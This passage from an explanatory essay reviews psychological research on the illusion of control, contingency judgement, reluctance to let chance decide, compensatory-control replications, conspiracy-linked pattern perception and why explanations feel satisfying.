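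Some evidence points the other way. In *The deployment of personal luck* (2002), people who had a choice in a game of chance felt luckier and rated their chance of winning higher. But choosers may have picked an option they already thought was lucky, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one with the boxes. Roberts and colleagues avoided the problem by paying people for heads and letting some of them choose which of two virtual coins to toss. Early heads raised the choosers' expectations of later heads no more than those of people who had no choice.

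Klusowski and colleagues did not test competition, familiarity or active involvement, so those parts of Langer's theory may still be right. A single online bet is also very different from an evening at a casino. Ladouceur's group asked experienced gamblers to say their thoughts aloud at a slot machine or roulette table, and classified most of the thoughts as irrational or mistaken. Some slot machines have a button that stops the reels. Pressing it cannot affect the result, which the machine determines when the reels start to spin, but many gamblers who press it and win feel that they caused the win.

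### Judging control from results

Lottery players know the rules of the game, but in much of life people have to work out from experience whether an action does anything. Psychologists call this contingency learning. The usual measure of contingency is ΔP ("delta P"):

ΔP = probability of the outcome when one acts − probability of the outcome when one does not act

If ΔP is 0, the outcome is just as common without the action. Suppose a doctor gives a remedy to 30 of 40 patients:

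| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the remedy | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Did not take it | 8 | 2 | 80% |

ΔP = 24/30 − 8/10 = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0

These patients give no sign that the remedy works, but the doctor has seen 24 people take it and get better, which can easily feel like proof. To judge the remedy properly, the doctor also has to notice the eight untreated patients who recovered, and compare recovery rates instead of counts. If the doctor had treated all 40 patients, there would be no untreated group for comparison. The Israeli flight instructors had the same problem because they criticised every bad landing.

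If only 20% of patients recovered with or without the remedy, ΔP would still be 0. But the doctor would have seen 24 treated patients fail to recover, and would probably trust the remedy less. Researchers call the overall frequency of the good outcome the outcome density, and people tend to feel more control when it is higher.

In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, Studer, Geniole and colleagues (2020) asked 70 people to light a bulb on a screen by pressing one of two buttons, neither of which had any effect. The bulb lit up on 30%, 50% or 70% of trials, depending on the group, and people whose bulb lit up more often felt more in control. In a second experiment with 99 men, the bulb lit up on 25% or 75% of trials, and the 75% group rated their control roughly 30 points higher on a 100-point scale.

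The belief may also affect how long people keep trying. In the first experiment, participants then played for money, with the bulb lighting up half the time for everyone and the rewards shrinking. The 70% group completed 169 trials on average, compared with 148 for the 30% group. In the second experiment, men from the 75% group stayed longer in a rigged competition they were likely to lose. But their ratings of control did not account for the extra persistence, so they may have stayed for another reason, such as being used to winning.

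Expectations can make the problem worse. A doctor who already trusts a remedy will tend to use it more often, and so will see more recoveries after using it. *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior* (2015) describes a test of whether beliefs affect judgements in this way, by changing how often people act. In *Beyond mediation*, Vera, Montoro and colleagues (2025) report an online experiment with 150 psychology students. Students who expected a medicine to work better showed a stronger illusion of control. Their behaviour explained only part of the difference, and expectations also had a direct effect. Some students gave the medicine on every trial and others never gave it, so neither group could compare what happened with and without it.

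### Accidental correlations

Even if ΔP is 0 in the long run, it may not be 0 in the trials a person has seen. In the light-bulb experiment, participants rated their control after every 30 trials. If someone pressed each button 15 times and the bulb lit up half the time at random, the rates at which it lit up after each button would still differ by about 14 percentage points on average. A person could correctly notice such a gap but wrongly conclude that their choice of button caused it.

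In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, Yon, Bunce and Press (2020) looked for this kind of error in a movement task. They asked 48 people to make circles with a hand they could not see while watching a dot on a screen. On half of the 300 trials the dot followed the hand, and on the other half it replayed a movement from an earlier trial. Participants knew that the two kinds of trial were equally common. They claimed control on 88% of the trials when they had it and on 36% of the trials when they did not.

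These false claims were more common when the replayed movement happened to match what the person's hand was doing. The researchers compared two models of how people decided. In the first, people responded only to the match between hand and dot. In the second, they could also start out inclined to claim control. The first model accounted for 66.5% of the variation between people in the strength of the illusion, and allowing for that inclination raised the figure only to 66.9%. Most of the difference between people therefore seemed to come from how they used the evidence, and an inflated belief in their own powers wasn't needed to explain it.

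Yon and colleagues say this demonstrates that the illusion *can* arise in this way. One of their simulations, based only on people's sensitivity to the match, produced a bias towards claiming control, but it was about a third as strong as the bias people actually showed. The dot task also forced people to decide from two seconds of movement, with no other information about who was in control.

Accidental correlations can't fully explain the light-bulb results either. Random differences in how often the bulb lights up after each button should be just as large when it lights up on 30% of trials as when it lights up on 70%. Yet people in the 70% group felt they had more control, so they were probably giving extra weight to trials when they pressed a button and the light came on.

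### When people underestimate their control

Most experiments on the illusion of control give people no control at all, so any mistake must be an overestimate. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, also tested people who had a lot of control. Collins, in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes the design as one in which a mouse click worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. Across three studies, people with a great deal of control underestimated it.

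Gino and colleagues concluded that people simply make imperfect estimates of how much control they have. Someone who is unsure might report a figure one-fifth of the way from the truth towards 50%, which would be 10% if they had no control and 90% if they had complete control. The same caution would look like an illusion of control in the first case and excessive modesty in the second.

Researchers have questioned the data in some of Gino's other papers. Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors can state who collected the data for their joint work, has a page on this paper. An independent replication would make the finding more secure. But the argument about one-sided errors does not depend on these data, and it also applies to the light-bulb experiments.

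People who misjudge how much control they have can still lose money. People have no control over the result of a lottery or a roulette spin, so they can only err by overestimating their control. Financial trading is harder to judge because skill may matter, and a trader who overestimates their skill may still have some control.

Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues (2003), in *Trading on illusions*, used a computer task to measure the illusion of control in 107 traders from four organisations. Traders with a stronger illusion received lower performance ratings from their managers and earned less in total. Overestimating their control may have made them trade badly, for instance by ignoring signs that a strategy was failing. But the study found only a correlation, so some other difference between the traders could explain both the illusion and the poorer results. Managers' ratings and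 pay can also reflect luck.

A false belief in control can still comfort people. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Some had a dial that the researchers said could reduce the amount of gas. The dial did nothing, but these patients felt less anxious and had fewer symptoms of panic. Their belief in control came from the researchers rather than from themselves.

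## Do people dislike chance as an answer?

People who know how a misfortune happened may still want to know why it happened to them. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard (1937), in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande*, described how the Azande of central Africa explained the collapse of a granary. People sat under these heavy structures to escape the midday heat, and occasionally one collapsed on them. The Azande knew that termites had eaten through the supports, but they also asked why the granary fell when these particular people were sitting under it. Evans-Pritchard thought this question had no answer, because two unconnected chains of events had happened to coincide. The Azande attributed the coincidence to witchcraft.

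The Azande believed that witchcraft acted together with natural causes. In the chapter *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, Evans-Pritchard writes that they called it the "second spear", after the custom by which the first two hunters to spear an animal share the meat. If an elephant killed a man, the elephant was the first spear and witchcraft the second. A boy who had cut his foot on a tree stump reasoned the same way. He agreed that the stump had grown there naturally, but he had been looking out for stumps, as he always did, and had avoided them on other days. He concluded that something special must have caused the accident this time.

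Evans-Pritchard thought witchcraft mattered to the Azande because it was the one cause they could do something about. If a man speared a fellow tribesman, the Azande put the killer to death and did not look for a witch, but if the killer came from another tribe, the victim's relatives or prince did look for one. In both cases they could have asked why this man died on this day, so they seem to have wanted someone to hold responsible more than they wanted to explain away coincidence. The explanation was not very soothing either, since Azande who thought a neighbour had bewitched them were usually angry.

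### Believing that things happen for a reason

*World assumptions and their role when facing trauma in urban Sierra Leone* describes interviews with 16 students. Ten attributed events to a destiny given by God, and only one said that things happen at random. But religious people may attribute events to destiny because their religion teaches it, not because they dislike chance.

Atheists provide a better test. ProSocial World's *Meant to be* describes interviews with religious people and atheists in Britain and the United States about important events in their lives. Religious people were much more likely to see a purpose in these events, but half of the atheists also explained at least one event this way. One participant who had lost a job that day wondered whether the loss was "meant to happen" so that a better job could come along.

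Such thoughts may come from a habit of thinking about other people. Banerjee and Bloom (2014), in *Why did this happen to me?*, found that people who were better at working out what others think and want were more likely to believe in fate and to see a purpose behind events in their own lives. Scientific American's *People with Asperger's less likely to see purpose behind the events* reports that atheists often said that "things just happen", as if they had thought of a purpose and rejected it. People with Asperger's, who tend to find social thinking harder, said this less often, perhaps because a purpose had not occurred to them.

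If this is right, people can see purpose everywhere without minding chance. *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* links a strong tendency to see purpose in events to how people learn which things go together, and notes that seeing such purpose can comfort some people and distress others, such as those with paranoia.

People also invent rules for outcomes that are partly random. *People generate naïve theories to explain probabilistic outcomes* (Bosch, 2025) describes a mock online game in which, for instance, four out of six bananas lost participants ten points and the other two lost them nothing. Most participants came up with a rule, such as that the penalized bananas were fresher, whether or not the rule predicted the penalties. The study was exploratory, and it is sensible to suspect a hidden rule in a game that somebody has designed. Participants may have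 been curious or trying to save points.

None of these studies compared how people feel when the same event is attributed to chance or to a cause, so they do not show that anyone dislikes chance as an answer.

### Tossing a coin for a hospital bed

Studies of decisions left to chance give more direct evidence that people dislike it. In *Decisions by coin toss*, Keren and Teigen (2010) described a hospital with one free intensive care bed and two people injured in a car crash, a 69-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man who had caused the crash but had more years of life ahead. Some participants judged whether the arguments for saving each patient were equally strong. Others said whether the doctors should choose the woman, choose the man or toss a coin. In a second experiment, participants said what would be fair, and in a third they considered which of two patients should get a kidney.

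| Scenario | Judged the arguments equally strong | Chose the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care bed | 59% | 17% |
| Intensive care bed, with a question about fairness | 76% | 36% |
| Kidney transplant | 53% | 26% |

Many people apparently thought the arguments were equal but still did not want the matter settled by a coin toss. Keren and Teigen also give examples from outside the laboratory. Italy reached the final of the 1968 European football championship by winning a coin toss against the Soviet Union. People disliked this so much that penalty kicks replaced the coin. A New York judge who tossed a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail was officially censured, although his critics did not say the sentence was wrong.

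Keren and Teigen suggest several reasons for this reluctance. Tossing a coin means giving up control, and it reminds people of gambling. A doctor who tosses one cannot give a reason to the family of the patient who loses, and may seem to be avoiding responsibility. Only the loss of control has much to do with disliking chance itself.

Two of their other findings suggest that people objected to more than randomness. People objected more to a coin than to "a random device" in general, although both leave the result to chance. A coin could also become acceptable when the decision-maker might be biased.

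People facing a hard choice of their own can even want to avoid responsibility for it. *Toss and Turn or Toss and Stop?* cites research in which people were more willing to hand over a decision if they might regret it or be blamed for it, and describes a coin toss as one way to do this. The same person might therefore welcome a coin toss when making their own choice but disapprove of a doctor who used one.

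### Objections to randomised experiments

Researchers also disagree about whether people object to random assignment in experiments. Suppose a school district wants to motivate its teachers. It could give them all a bonus, give them all extra holiday, or randomly give each teacher one or the other to see which works better. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found that people often approve of giving everyone either untested policy but disapprove of an experiment comparing the two. *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections* (2019) reports this research, which consisted of 16 studies with 5,873 participants across nine subject areas.

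In a letter, *The Minimum Mean Paradox* (2019), Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn replied that the result could appear even if nobody minded experiments. Their blog post *Experimentation Aversion* (2019) explains why with an example about desserts. Suppose 30% of people cannot eat dairy products, another 30% cannot eat peanuts, and nobody is in both groups. If everyone gets a dairy dessert, 30% will object, and the same is true of a peanut dessert. But if each person gets one of the two at random, 60% have reason to object, because they could get a dessert they cannot eat.

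The right comparison is therefore between the experiment and whichever policy each person likes less. Each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the missing comparison. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies, measured the correlation between the two ratings, and used it to pair ratings from the original data. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiment and an estimated 3.44 for the policy each person liked less. Assuming a stronger correlation raised the policy's average only to 3.51.

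In the other two scenarios, people still preferred the policies to the experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues thought this was because of how the scenarios were described. In one, a hospital director could remind doctors about infection control with either posters or badges. Only the version with an experiment mentioned both, which made the director seem to withhold a life-saving measure from some patients. In the other, a doctor who gave everyone the same drug seemed confident, while a doctor who ran an experiment seemed unsure which drug to use.

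*Is randomization repugnant?* (2020) describes five later preregistered studies by Heck, Chabris, Watts and Meyer, in which the same people rated the policies and the experiment. People often disapproved of an experiment while approving of both policies in it. This addresses the dessert problem, but an experiment can still make a doctor look unsure. Jesse Singal, writing for the British Psychological Society, concluded that no single simple factor explained the objections.

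All these studies are about using chance to make decisions. Someone may be appalled by a doctor who tosses a coin to choose between two patients and still accept that one of them recovered by luck.

### Does losing control make people see patterns?

Psychologists most often propose a need for control as the motive. They suggest that people who feel they lack influence become uncomfortable and look for order elsewhere to make the world seem more predictable. This differs from the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their own influence.

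The best-known evidence is a set of six experiments by Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*. They made some participants feel a lack of control, for instance by giving them random feedback on a task or asking them to remember an event they could not control. Then they measured whether these people saw more patterns than a comparison group. These were the main results:

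| How the researchers reduced control | What they measured | Lacking control | Comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random feedback | Desire for structure | 44.9 | 38.2 | 0.045 |
| Random feedback | Images seen in 12 grainy pictures without any | 5.2 | 3.5 | 0.09 |
| Memory of lacking control | Belief in superstitious connections | 4.9 | 3.5 | 0.05 |
| Memory of a threat they could not control | Images seen in 10 pictures of random dots | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
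| News of a volatile stock market | Negative statements remembered about a company (true number: 4) | 5.0 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| Memory of lacking control | Images seen in grainy pictures without any | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.03 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if lacking control had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

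In the fourth experiment, everyone remembered a threatening event, so threat alone could not explain the difference. The last experiment included a third group, who remembered lacking control but then thought about a value that was important to them. This group saw only 3.2 images on average. Whitson and Galinsky took this as evidence that seeing patterns served an emotional need, which disappeared once people felt better about themselves. The p-value for this experiment comes from comparing the people who remembered lacking control, but did not think about a value, with the other two groups combined.

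In the stock market experiment, participants read statements about the financial performance of two companies. Company A had 16 positive and 8 negative statements, and company B had 8 positive and 4 negative, the same proportion. Of the people who had read that the market was stable, 58% chose to invest in B. Of those who had read that it was volatile, only 25% chose B, and this group also remembered more negative statements about B than they had read. But reading that a market is volatile differs from feeling a loss of control, and an investor who expects trouble has good reason to choose the company with more information available.

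The statistics are also weak. Each experiment had between 25 and 50 participants. Whitson and Galinsky reported ten comparisons meant to show the effect, including some not in the table, with p-values from 0.02 to 0.09. If the effect were real and each comparison had an 80% chance of reaching significance, about 59% of the p-values should have been below 0.01, but none were. Whitson and Galinsky acknowledged that their samples were small, but argued that the effects were large and always in the same direction. Small studies can give that impression if the successful ones are more likely to be published.

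### The theory of compensatory control

Aaron Kay and colleagues applied the same idea to religion and politics. According to their theory of compensatory control, people who cannot control events themselves turn to something that seems to keep order, such as God or the government. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2008 experiment by Kay's team in which participants remembered a pleasant event that they either had or had not controlled. Those who had lacked control then expressed a stronger belief in a God who controls events, but not in a God who merely created the world. Each group had only nine people.

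Many studies seemed to support the theory. In *Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition* (2013), Greenaway, Louis and Hornsey asked 85 students to remember having or lacking control. Those who remembered lacking it believed more strongly that some people can foresee the future, averaging 2.75 on a 7-point scale, compared with 2.17 for the others. Another experiment, with 53 participants, suggested that this belief could help. People who read that psychologists had found evidence of precognition felt more in control of their lives than people who read that the evidence was bad. The p-values, 0.029 and 0.046, were also close to the threshold.

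Other findings fit the theory less well. In *Are There Advantages to Believing in Fate?*, people who remembered having no choice became more inclined to think they could negotiate with fate, but not more fatalistic. If they had just wanted something to be in charge, fatalism should have appealed to them too. *Lacking Control* describes two experiments in which people who lacked control in a bad situation saw more patterns that were not there, while people who lacked control in a good situation saw fewer.

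In 2015 Landau, Kay and Whitson combined 55 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between a threat to control and a search for structure. A correlation of that size means that threats to control account for about 6% of the variance in how much people search for structure. They found no sign that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished.

### Repeating the experiments

In *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018), Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder report seven experiments testing whether threats to people's sense of control affect magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, belief in the paranormal and the tendency to detect living agents. They found no convincing effect on any of these. Their Bayesian analysis found positive evidence that there was no effect, which a non-significant result alone does not provide because the study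 may have been too small.

Van Elk and Lodder also reanalysed the 55 studies. Hoogeveen and colleagues explain that the earlier analysis had overstated the uncertainty of each result, possibly because of a coding error, and that this had hidden signs of missing studies. After correcting for the missing studies, van Elk and Lodder estimated the average correlation at 0.19, or about 3.5% of the variance. If that is the true size of the effect, Kay's original experiment had only about a 12% chance of detecting it.

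Kay then joined Hoogeveen and colleagues in repeating the experiment with 438 people in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States. The researchers and reviewers agreed on the analysis before collecting any data. Belief in a controlling God, on a 7-point scale, came out as follows:

| Country | Remembered having control | Remembered lacking control | Likelihood ratio in favour of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
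| Netherlands | 2.76 | 2.55 | 5.4 |
| United States | 3.20 | 3.37 | 11.2 |

The memories had not changed how much control people felt they had over their lives in general. Those in the second group rated their control over the remembered event much lower, so participants had followed the instructions. But the events were often trivial. One person described a dinner at which a neighbour quietly paid the bill, a loss of control that was unlikely to be frightening.

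This makes the replication a poor test of the broader theory, because people who do not feel they have lost control have nothing to compensate for. The replication still undermines the original finding, which came from the same task with the same kind of pleasant memory. Defenders of the theory cannot easily dismiss the task as too weak to affect anyone while still relying on the results it produced in 2008.

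Kay and colleagues originally tested the task's effect on feelings of control in a separate study. They reasoned that expressing belief in a controlling God would restore people's sense of control, so asking about it afterwards would miss the loss. But in the replication, belief in God did not rise, so there was no sign of this recovery.

Other researchers, including Galinsky, had argued that memory tasks like this one fail when people struggle to think of a suitable event. In the replication, 70 people said they could not remember one. Leaving them out made little difference to the result, and the time people spent on the task, a rough measure of difficulty, did not explain it either.

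The evidence that a brief loss of control makes people see patterns or turn to God is weak. Experiments with stronger threats to control might still find an effect, but such threats would be hard to create ethically.

The American sample showed one sign of a connection. People who generally felt less in control of their lives believed somewhat more in a controlling God, though no such correlation appeared in the Netherlands. The American result could mean that belief in God makes up for a lack of control, or that people feel less in control because they already believe God decides what happens.

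### Seeing patterns and believing in conspiracies

Seeing patterns in noise is linked to belief in conspiracies, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence about loss of control. Van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017), in *Connecting the dots*, showed 264 Americans ten sequences of ten random coin tosses and asked how random or determined each one was. People who thought the tosses were more determined tended to believe more in well-known conspiracy theories (r = 0.37), an invented conspiracy about the energy drink Red Bull (r = 0.44) and the supernatural (r = 0.38). Their ratings of the tosses explained 14% to 19% of the variance in these beliefs.

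In their second study, van Prooijen and colleagues tested whether seeing patterns causes these beliefs. They told some people to look for patterns in the tosses and reminded others that the tosses were random. The first group did see more patterns, rating them at 4.03 out of 7 compared with 3.32, but they did not believe more in conspiracies or the supernatural. The researchers calculated an indirect effect, because the instructions affected pattern-seeing and pattern-seeing was correlated with belief. But that correlation could have other causes, and they accepted that they could not draw conclusions about causes without a direct effect.

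In their third study, some participants looked at paintings by Jackson Pollock, with their seemingly chaotic splashes of paint, and others at Victor Vasarely's orderly geometric designs. People who saw patterns in the Pollocks tended to believe more in conspiracies, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.31 on the two measures. For the Vasarelys, where the patterns were obvious, the correlations were close to zero, which makes it less likely that believers simply give high ratings to everything. But people who said they were familiar with the paintings also believed more in conspiracies. Hardly anyone should have recognised the paintings, so some participants may have had a general tendency to claim too much.

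The connection may also depend on how researchers measure it. In a study cited by van Prooijen and colleagues, Dieguez, Wagner-Egger and Gauvrit asked people to judge the randomness of sequences that varied in complexity. They found no relationship between those judgments and belief in conspiracies.

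## What makes an explanation feel right?

People can enjoy an explanation even when they are content with chance. Psychologists use the term "explanatory satisfaction" for the pleasant feeling that an explanation has answered a question. People can get this feeling even when nothing is at stake, such as when they learn why some stars explode. The feeling would be a good guide to what to believe if true explanations reliably felt better than false ones. Otherwise, people may accept a cause for a largely random event just because the explanation feels like a good one.

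### Why explaining might be pleasant

In a 1998 paper called "Explanation as Orgasm", the psychologist Alison Gopnik argued that the pleasure of explaining leads people to work out what causes what, just as sexual pleasure leads them to have sex and so to have children. Cognition and Culture's *Explanations as orgasms* describes the two feelings in this account as "hmm", the curiosity that starts a search, and "aha", the pleasure of finding an answer.

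Gopnik's theory allows for false explanations that feel satisfying, just as people can enjoy sex without conceiving a child. The pleasure only has to lead to enough learning overall. This makes the theory hard to test, because it is compatible with people finding many false explanations satisfying.

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that the feeling of understanding is a poor sign of accuracy, because false explanations can produce it too. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy was sure that the Earth lay at the centre of the universe, and the physician Galen blamed melancholy on black bile. Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre, was much closer to the truth than Ptolemy. He wrote that the mind "shudders" at the alternatives, but that reaction was not evidence that he was right.

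Trout traced the feeling that an explanation is right partly to hindsight bias and partly to overconfidence. In a 1977 experiment that Trout cites, people answered questions about common causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right about 99% of the time, but they were right only 73% of the time. At odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, this rose to 85% to 90%. Trout feared that such confidence makes people think they can stop looking for a better explanation.

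These figures show that people were far too confident, although their most confident answers were right more often. The figures also concern facts rather than explanations. In *Making Sense of Understanding*, the philosopher Henk de Regt accused Trout of dismissing understanding as irrelevant to knowledge. *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* answers that this misreads the argument. Trout claimed that the feeling is a valid sign of understanding only when the explanation is accurate, and people cannot tell from the feeling whether it is.

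### Does satisfaction follow learning?

Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, tested two views of what purpose satisfaction with an explanation serves. The feeling might depend on how much people learn from each explanation. Or it might just keep them asking questions, as enjoying food keeps people eating even when a meal has little nutritional value.

In the first of five studies, 184 people rated answers from a children's reference book. In the second, 396 people rated answers from introductory textbooks. In both, people were more satisfied with an answer when they felt they had learned something new and expected it to be useful. This held after the researchers accounted for other qualities, such as how simple or broad the answer seemed.

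The second and third studies used a multiple-choice test to measure what people had actually learned. In the third and fourth, people wrote down what they remembered, and a computer compared this with the original. The figures below show how satisfaction changed, in standard deviations, for each extra standard deviation of learning. They are only roughly comparable, because the analyses adjusted for different things.

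| Study | Measure of learning | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Second | Feeling of having learned something new | 0.31 |
| Second | Multiple-choice score | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Third | Multiple-choice score | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Third | Accuracy of recall | 0.12 |
| Fourth | Accuracy of recall, good explanations | 0.08 |
| Fourth | Accuracy of recall, bad explanations | −0.03 (not significant) |

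The multiple-choice test had only four questions, and nobody took it before reading the answer, so it may have missed some learning. But recall was also only weakly related to satisfaction. In the third study, people who remembered nothing had been about half a point less satisfied, on a seven-point scale, than those who remembered something. Memory is also an imperfect measure of learning, since someone can remember a false explanation.

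In the fifth study, 204 people took a fake assessment that supposedly predicted which explanations would suit them. Liquin and Lombrozo then labelled explanations at random. People found an explanation more satisfying, by 0.24 standard deviations, when it was labelled as one they would learn a lot from. Other participants, whose labels predicted satisfaction instead, felt they had learned more from the explanations with a high prediction. So satisfaction and a feeling of learning can each produce the other, without any difference in the explanation.

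The studies gave less support to Trout's fear that satisfaction stops people from looking further. Reading an answer made people less curious about the question, but the drop was no larger among those who found the answer more satisfying. Satisfied readers were also more curious about related questions. But being curious about related questions is different from doubting the answer, and the researchers did not test whether satisfied readers would look for a rival explanation.

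### The preference for fewer causes

People often prefer explanations with few causes. *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) tested this preference in four experiments. Later studies have used similar stories about sick aliens. In one story, an alien called Treda has feverish muffets and wrinkled ears. Tritchet's syndrome would explain both symptoms. So would Morad's disease and a Humel infection together, since each causes one of the symptoms.

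Preferring the single disease is often sensible. Suppose each of the three diseases affects 10% of aliens, and having one doesn't affect the chance of having another. Then 10% of aliens have Tritchet's syndrome, but only 1% have both of the others (0.10 × 0.10), so the single disease is ten times as likely.

The preference becomes a mistake when the two diseases are common enough. If half of all aliens have Morad's disease and half have a Humel infection, 25% have both. With Tritchet's syndrome still at 10%, the pair is two and a half times as likely. Lombrozo found that people did favour the complex explanation, but only when the evidence for it was disproportionately strong. By one estimate, they needed about four times as much evidence as they should have, so many people would still choose Tritchet's syndrome here.

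In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) asked 233 people to estimate the probabilities themselves. On average, people thought a random alien had a 33% chance of having the single disease and a 23% chance of having the pair. They gave the single disease an 81% chance of producing both symptoms and the pair a 66% chance. When they judged how likely each explanation was to be right for the sick alien, they rated the single disease 35 percentage points higher than the pair.

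Much of that lead may be reasonable, given what people believed. If one of the two explanations must be right, applying Bayes' rule to the average estimates gives the single disease about 64% and the pair 36%, a lead of 28 points. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo calculated that simplicity added 27 points beyond people's own estimates, but they adjusted for those estimates with a straight-line model instead of Bayes' rule, so this figure probably overstates the error. When they supplied the probabilities in a second study, people still favoured the single disease more than those probabilities justified, but by less than before.

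People don't always prefer simpler explanations outside these puzzles. In *Inquiry, Theory-Formation, and the Phenomenology of Explanation*, Liquin and Lombrozo used real questions and answers and found that people were more satisfied by answers they rated as more complex, perhaps because those answers contained more information. Lim (2018) proposed that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains, and found support for this in five studies. Someone might then accept a single cause for a small fall in a share price but expect several for a crash.

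### Jargon that fills a gap

A circular explanation teaches people little because it only restates what it is supposed to explain. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, asked why some candy gives off sparks of light when crushed. The circular answer was, "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light took the form of electromagnetic waves, but it still didn't explain why crushing candy produces light.

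The researchers ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. The first three compared circular, minimal and complete explanations, and either added jargon to the text or replaced ordinary words with it. The table shows how many points the jargon added to the average rating or took away:

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing words | Ease of understanding, jargon added | Ease of understanding, jargon replacing words |
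|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, even when it made them harder to understand. Cruz and Lombrozo think people notice a gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical words fill it. People did report fewer gaps in circular explanations with jargon. Invented words, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", also worked, so the effect did not depend on knowing what the words meant. Jargon made the source seem more expert for both circular and complete explanations, but it did not make the complete ones more satisfying.

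Asking people to use the explanation roughly halved the advantage that jargon gave circular explanations. The advantage fell from about 1 point to about half a point in an experiment where people tried to answer a follow-up question, and from about 1.1 points to 0.5 in another where they tried to explain the phenomenon themselves.

The remaining satisfaction can be sensible, because a reader can take a technical term as a sign that experts have studied the subject and that somebody probably knows the full answer. That guess is reasonable for a chemistry textbook, but less safe for a market report that attributes a fall in share prices to "selling pressure". Every sale of a share has a buyer, so the phrase adds little to the fact that prices fell.

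### Irrelevant neuroscience and empty reasons

Details about the brain can also make an explanation feel right. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed people good and circular explanations of psychological findings, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. The neuroscience made the circular explanations more satisfying to people without training in the subject, but not to experts.

Later studies have mostly supported the general effect, but not every finding about it. A 2016 study by Hopkins and colleagues extended it to other sciences by adding irrelevant details about the smaller parts of the thing being explained. These details helped bad explanations more than good ones among people recruited online, but not among undergraduates. In their fourth study, Liquin and Lombrozo gave 525 people some of the same explanations, from psychology and physics. The irrelevant details raised satisfaction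 by 0.10 standard deviations, for good and bad explanations alike. Replacing a bad explanation with a good one raised it more, by 0.46. The details also made people feel they had learned more about the question, which statistically accounted for the whole increase in satisfaction, but people remembered the explanations no better.

Pictures of brains seem to add less to an explanation's persuasiveness than words about brains do. A well-known 2008 report suggested that a brain scan makes an article more convincing. In 2013 Robert Michael and colleagues described ten further experiments, with nearly 2,000 people, in which a brain image made little or no difference.

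The most famous example of an empty reason comes from a photocopier. In 1978 Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz described an experiment in which someone asked to go ahead of people who were about to make copies. The favour was small or large, depending on how many pages the person had. These are the shares of people who agreed:

| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
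| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| Being in a rush | 94% | 42% |

Popular accounts often leave out that the empty reason made no difference when the favour was large. The small-favour groups had only about 15 people each, so the gap between 60% and 93% amounts to about five people. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people did pay attention to reasons, even for small favours, and were more willing to help when the reason was something the other person could not control. Langer and colleagues disputed that interpretation. A person who lets someone use a photocopier also may not find the reason satisfying, and may just think it rude to argue over a few pages.

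### True details that tell people nothing

A story can also mislead people with details that are true but uninformative. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) asked 379 people to judge which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts, or which of two urns someone was drawing balls from. Participants gave a probability after each of ten rounds and earned more money for accurate answers.

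Everyone knew how informative the clues were. In each round, there was a 45% chance of a clue naming the thief, a 30% chance of one naming the innocent suspect, and a 25% chance of one naming neither. A clue naming a suspect therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.45 ÷ 0.30, or 1.5. A clue naming neither was equally likely whoever was guilty, so its likelihood ratio was 1 and it should not have changed anyone's mind. The urns worked the same way, with white balls as the uninformative result. A third group read the theft story but, in place of the uninformative clues, saw a message that there was no new information.

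| What people saw in uninformative rounds | How often they changed their estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A clue in the story | 76.3% | 14.2 |
| A white ball | 63.6% | 10.3 |
| A message that there was no new information | 61.7% | 5.1 |

After an uninformative clue, people often went back to exactly 50% rather than becoming persuaded that one suspect was guilty. Suppose someone starts at 50% and sees three more clues naming the first suspect than naming the second. The odds that the first suspect is guilty are then 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, which gives a probability of 77%. Returning to 50% ignores all of that evidence. People generally treated the next clue as if they were starting from 50%, so they had not just moved the slider by mistake.

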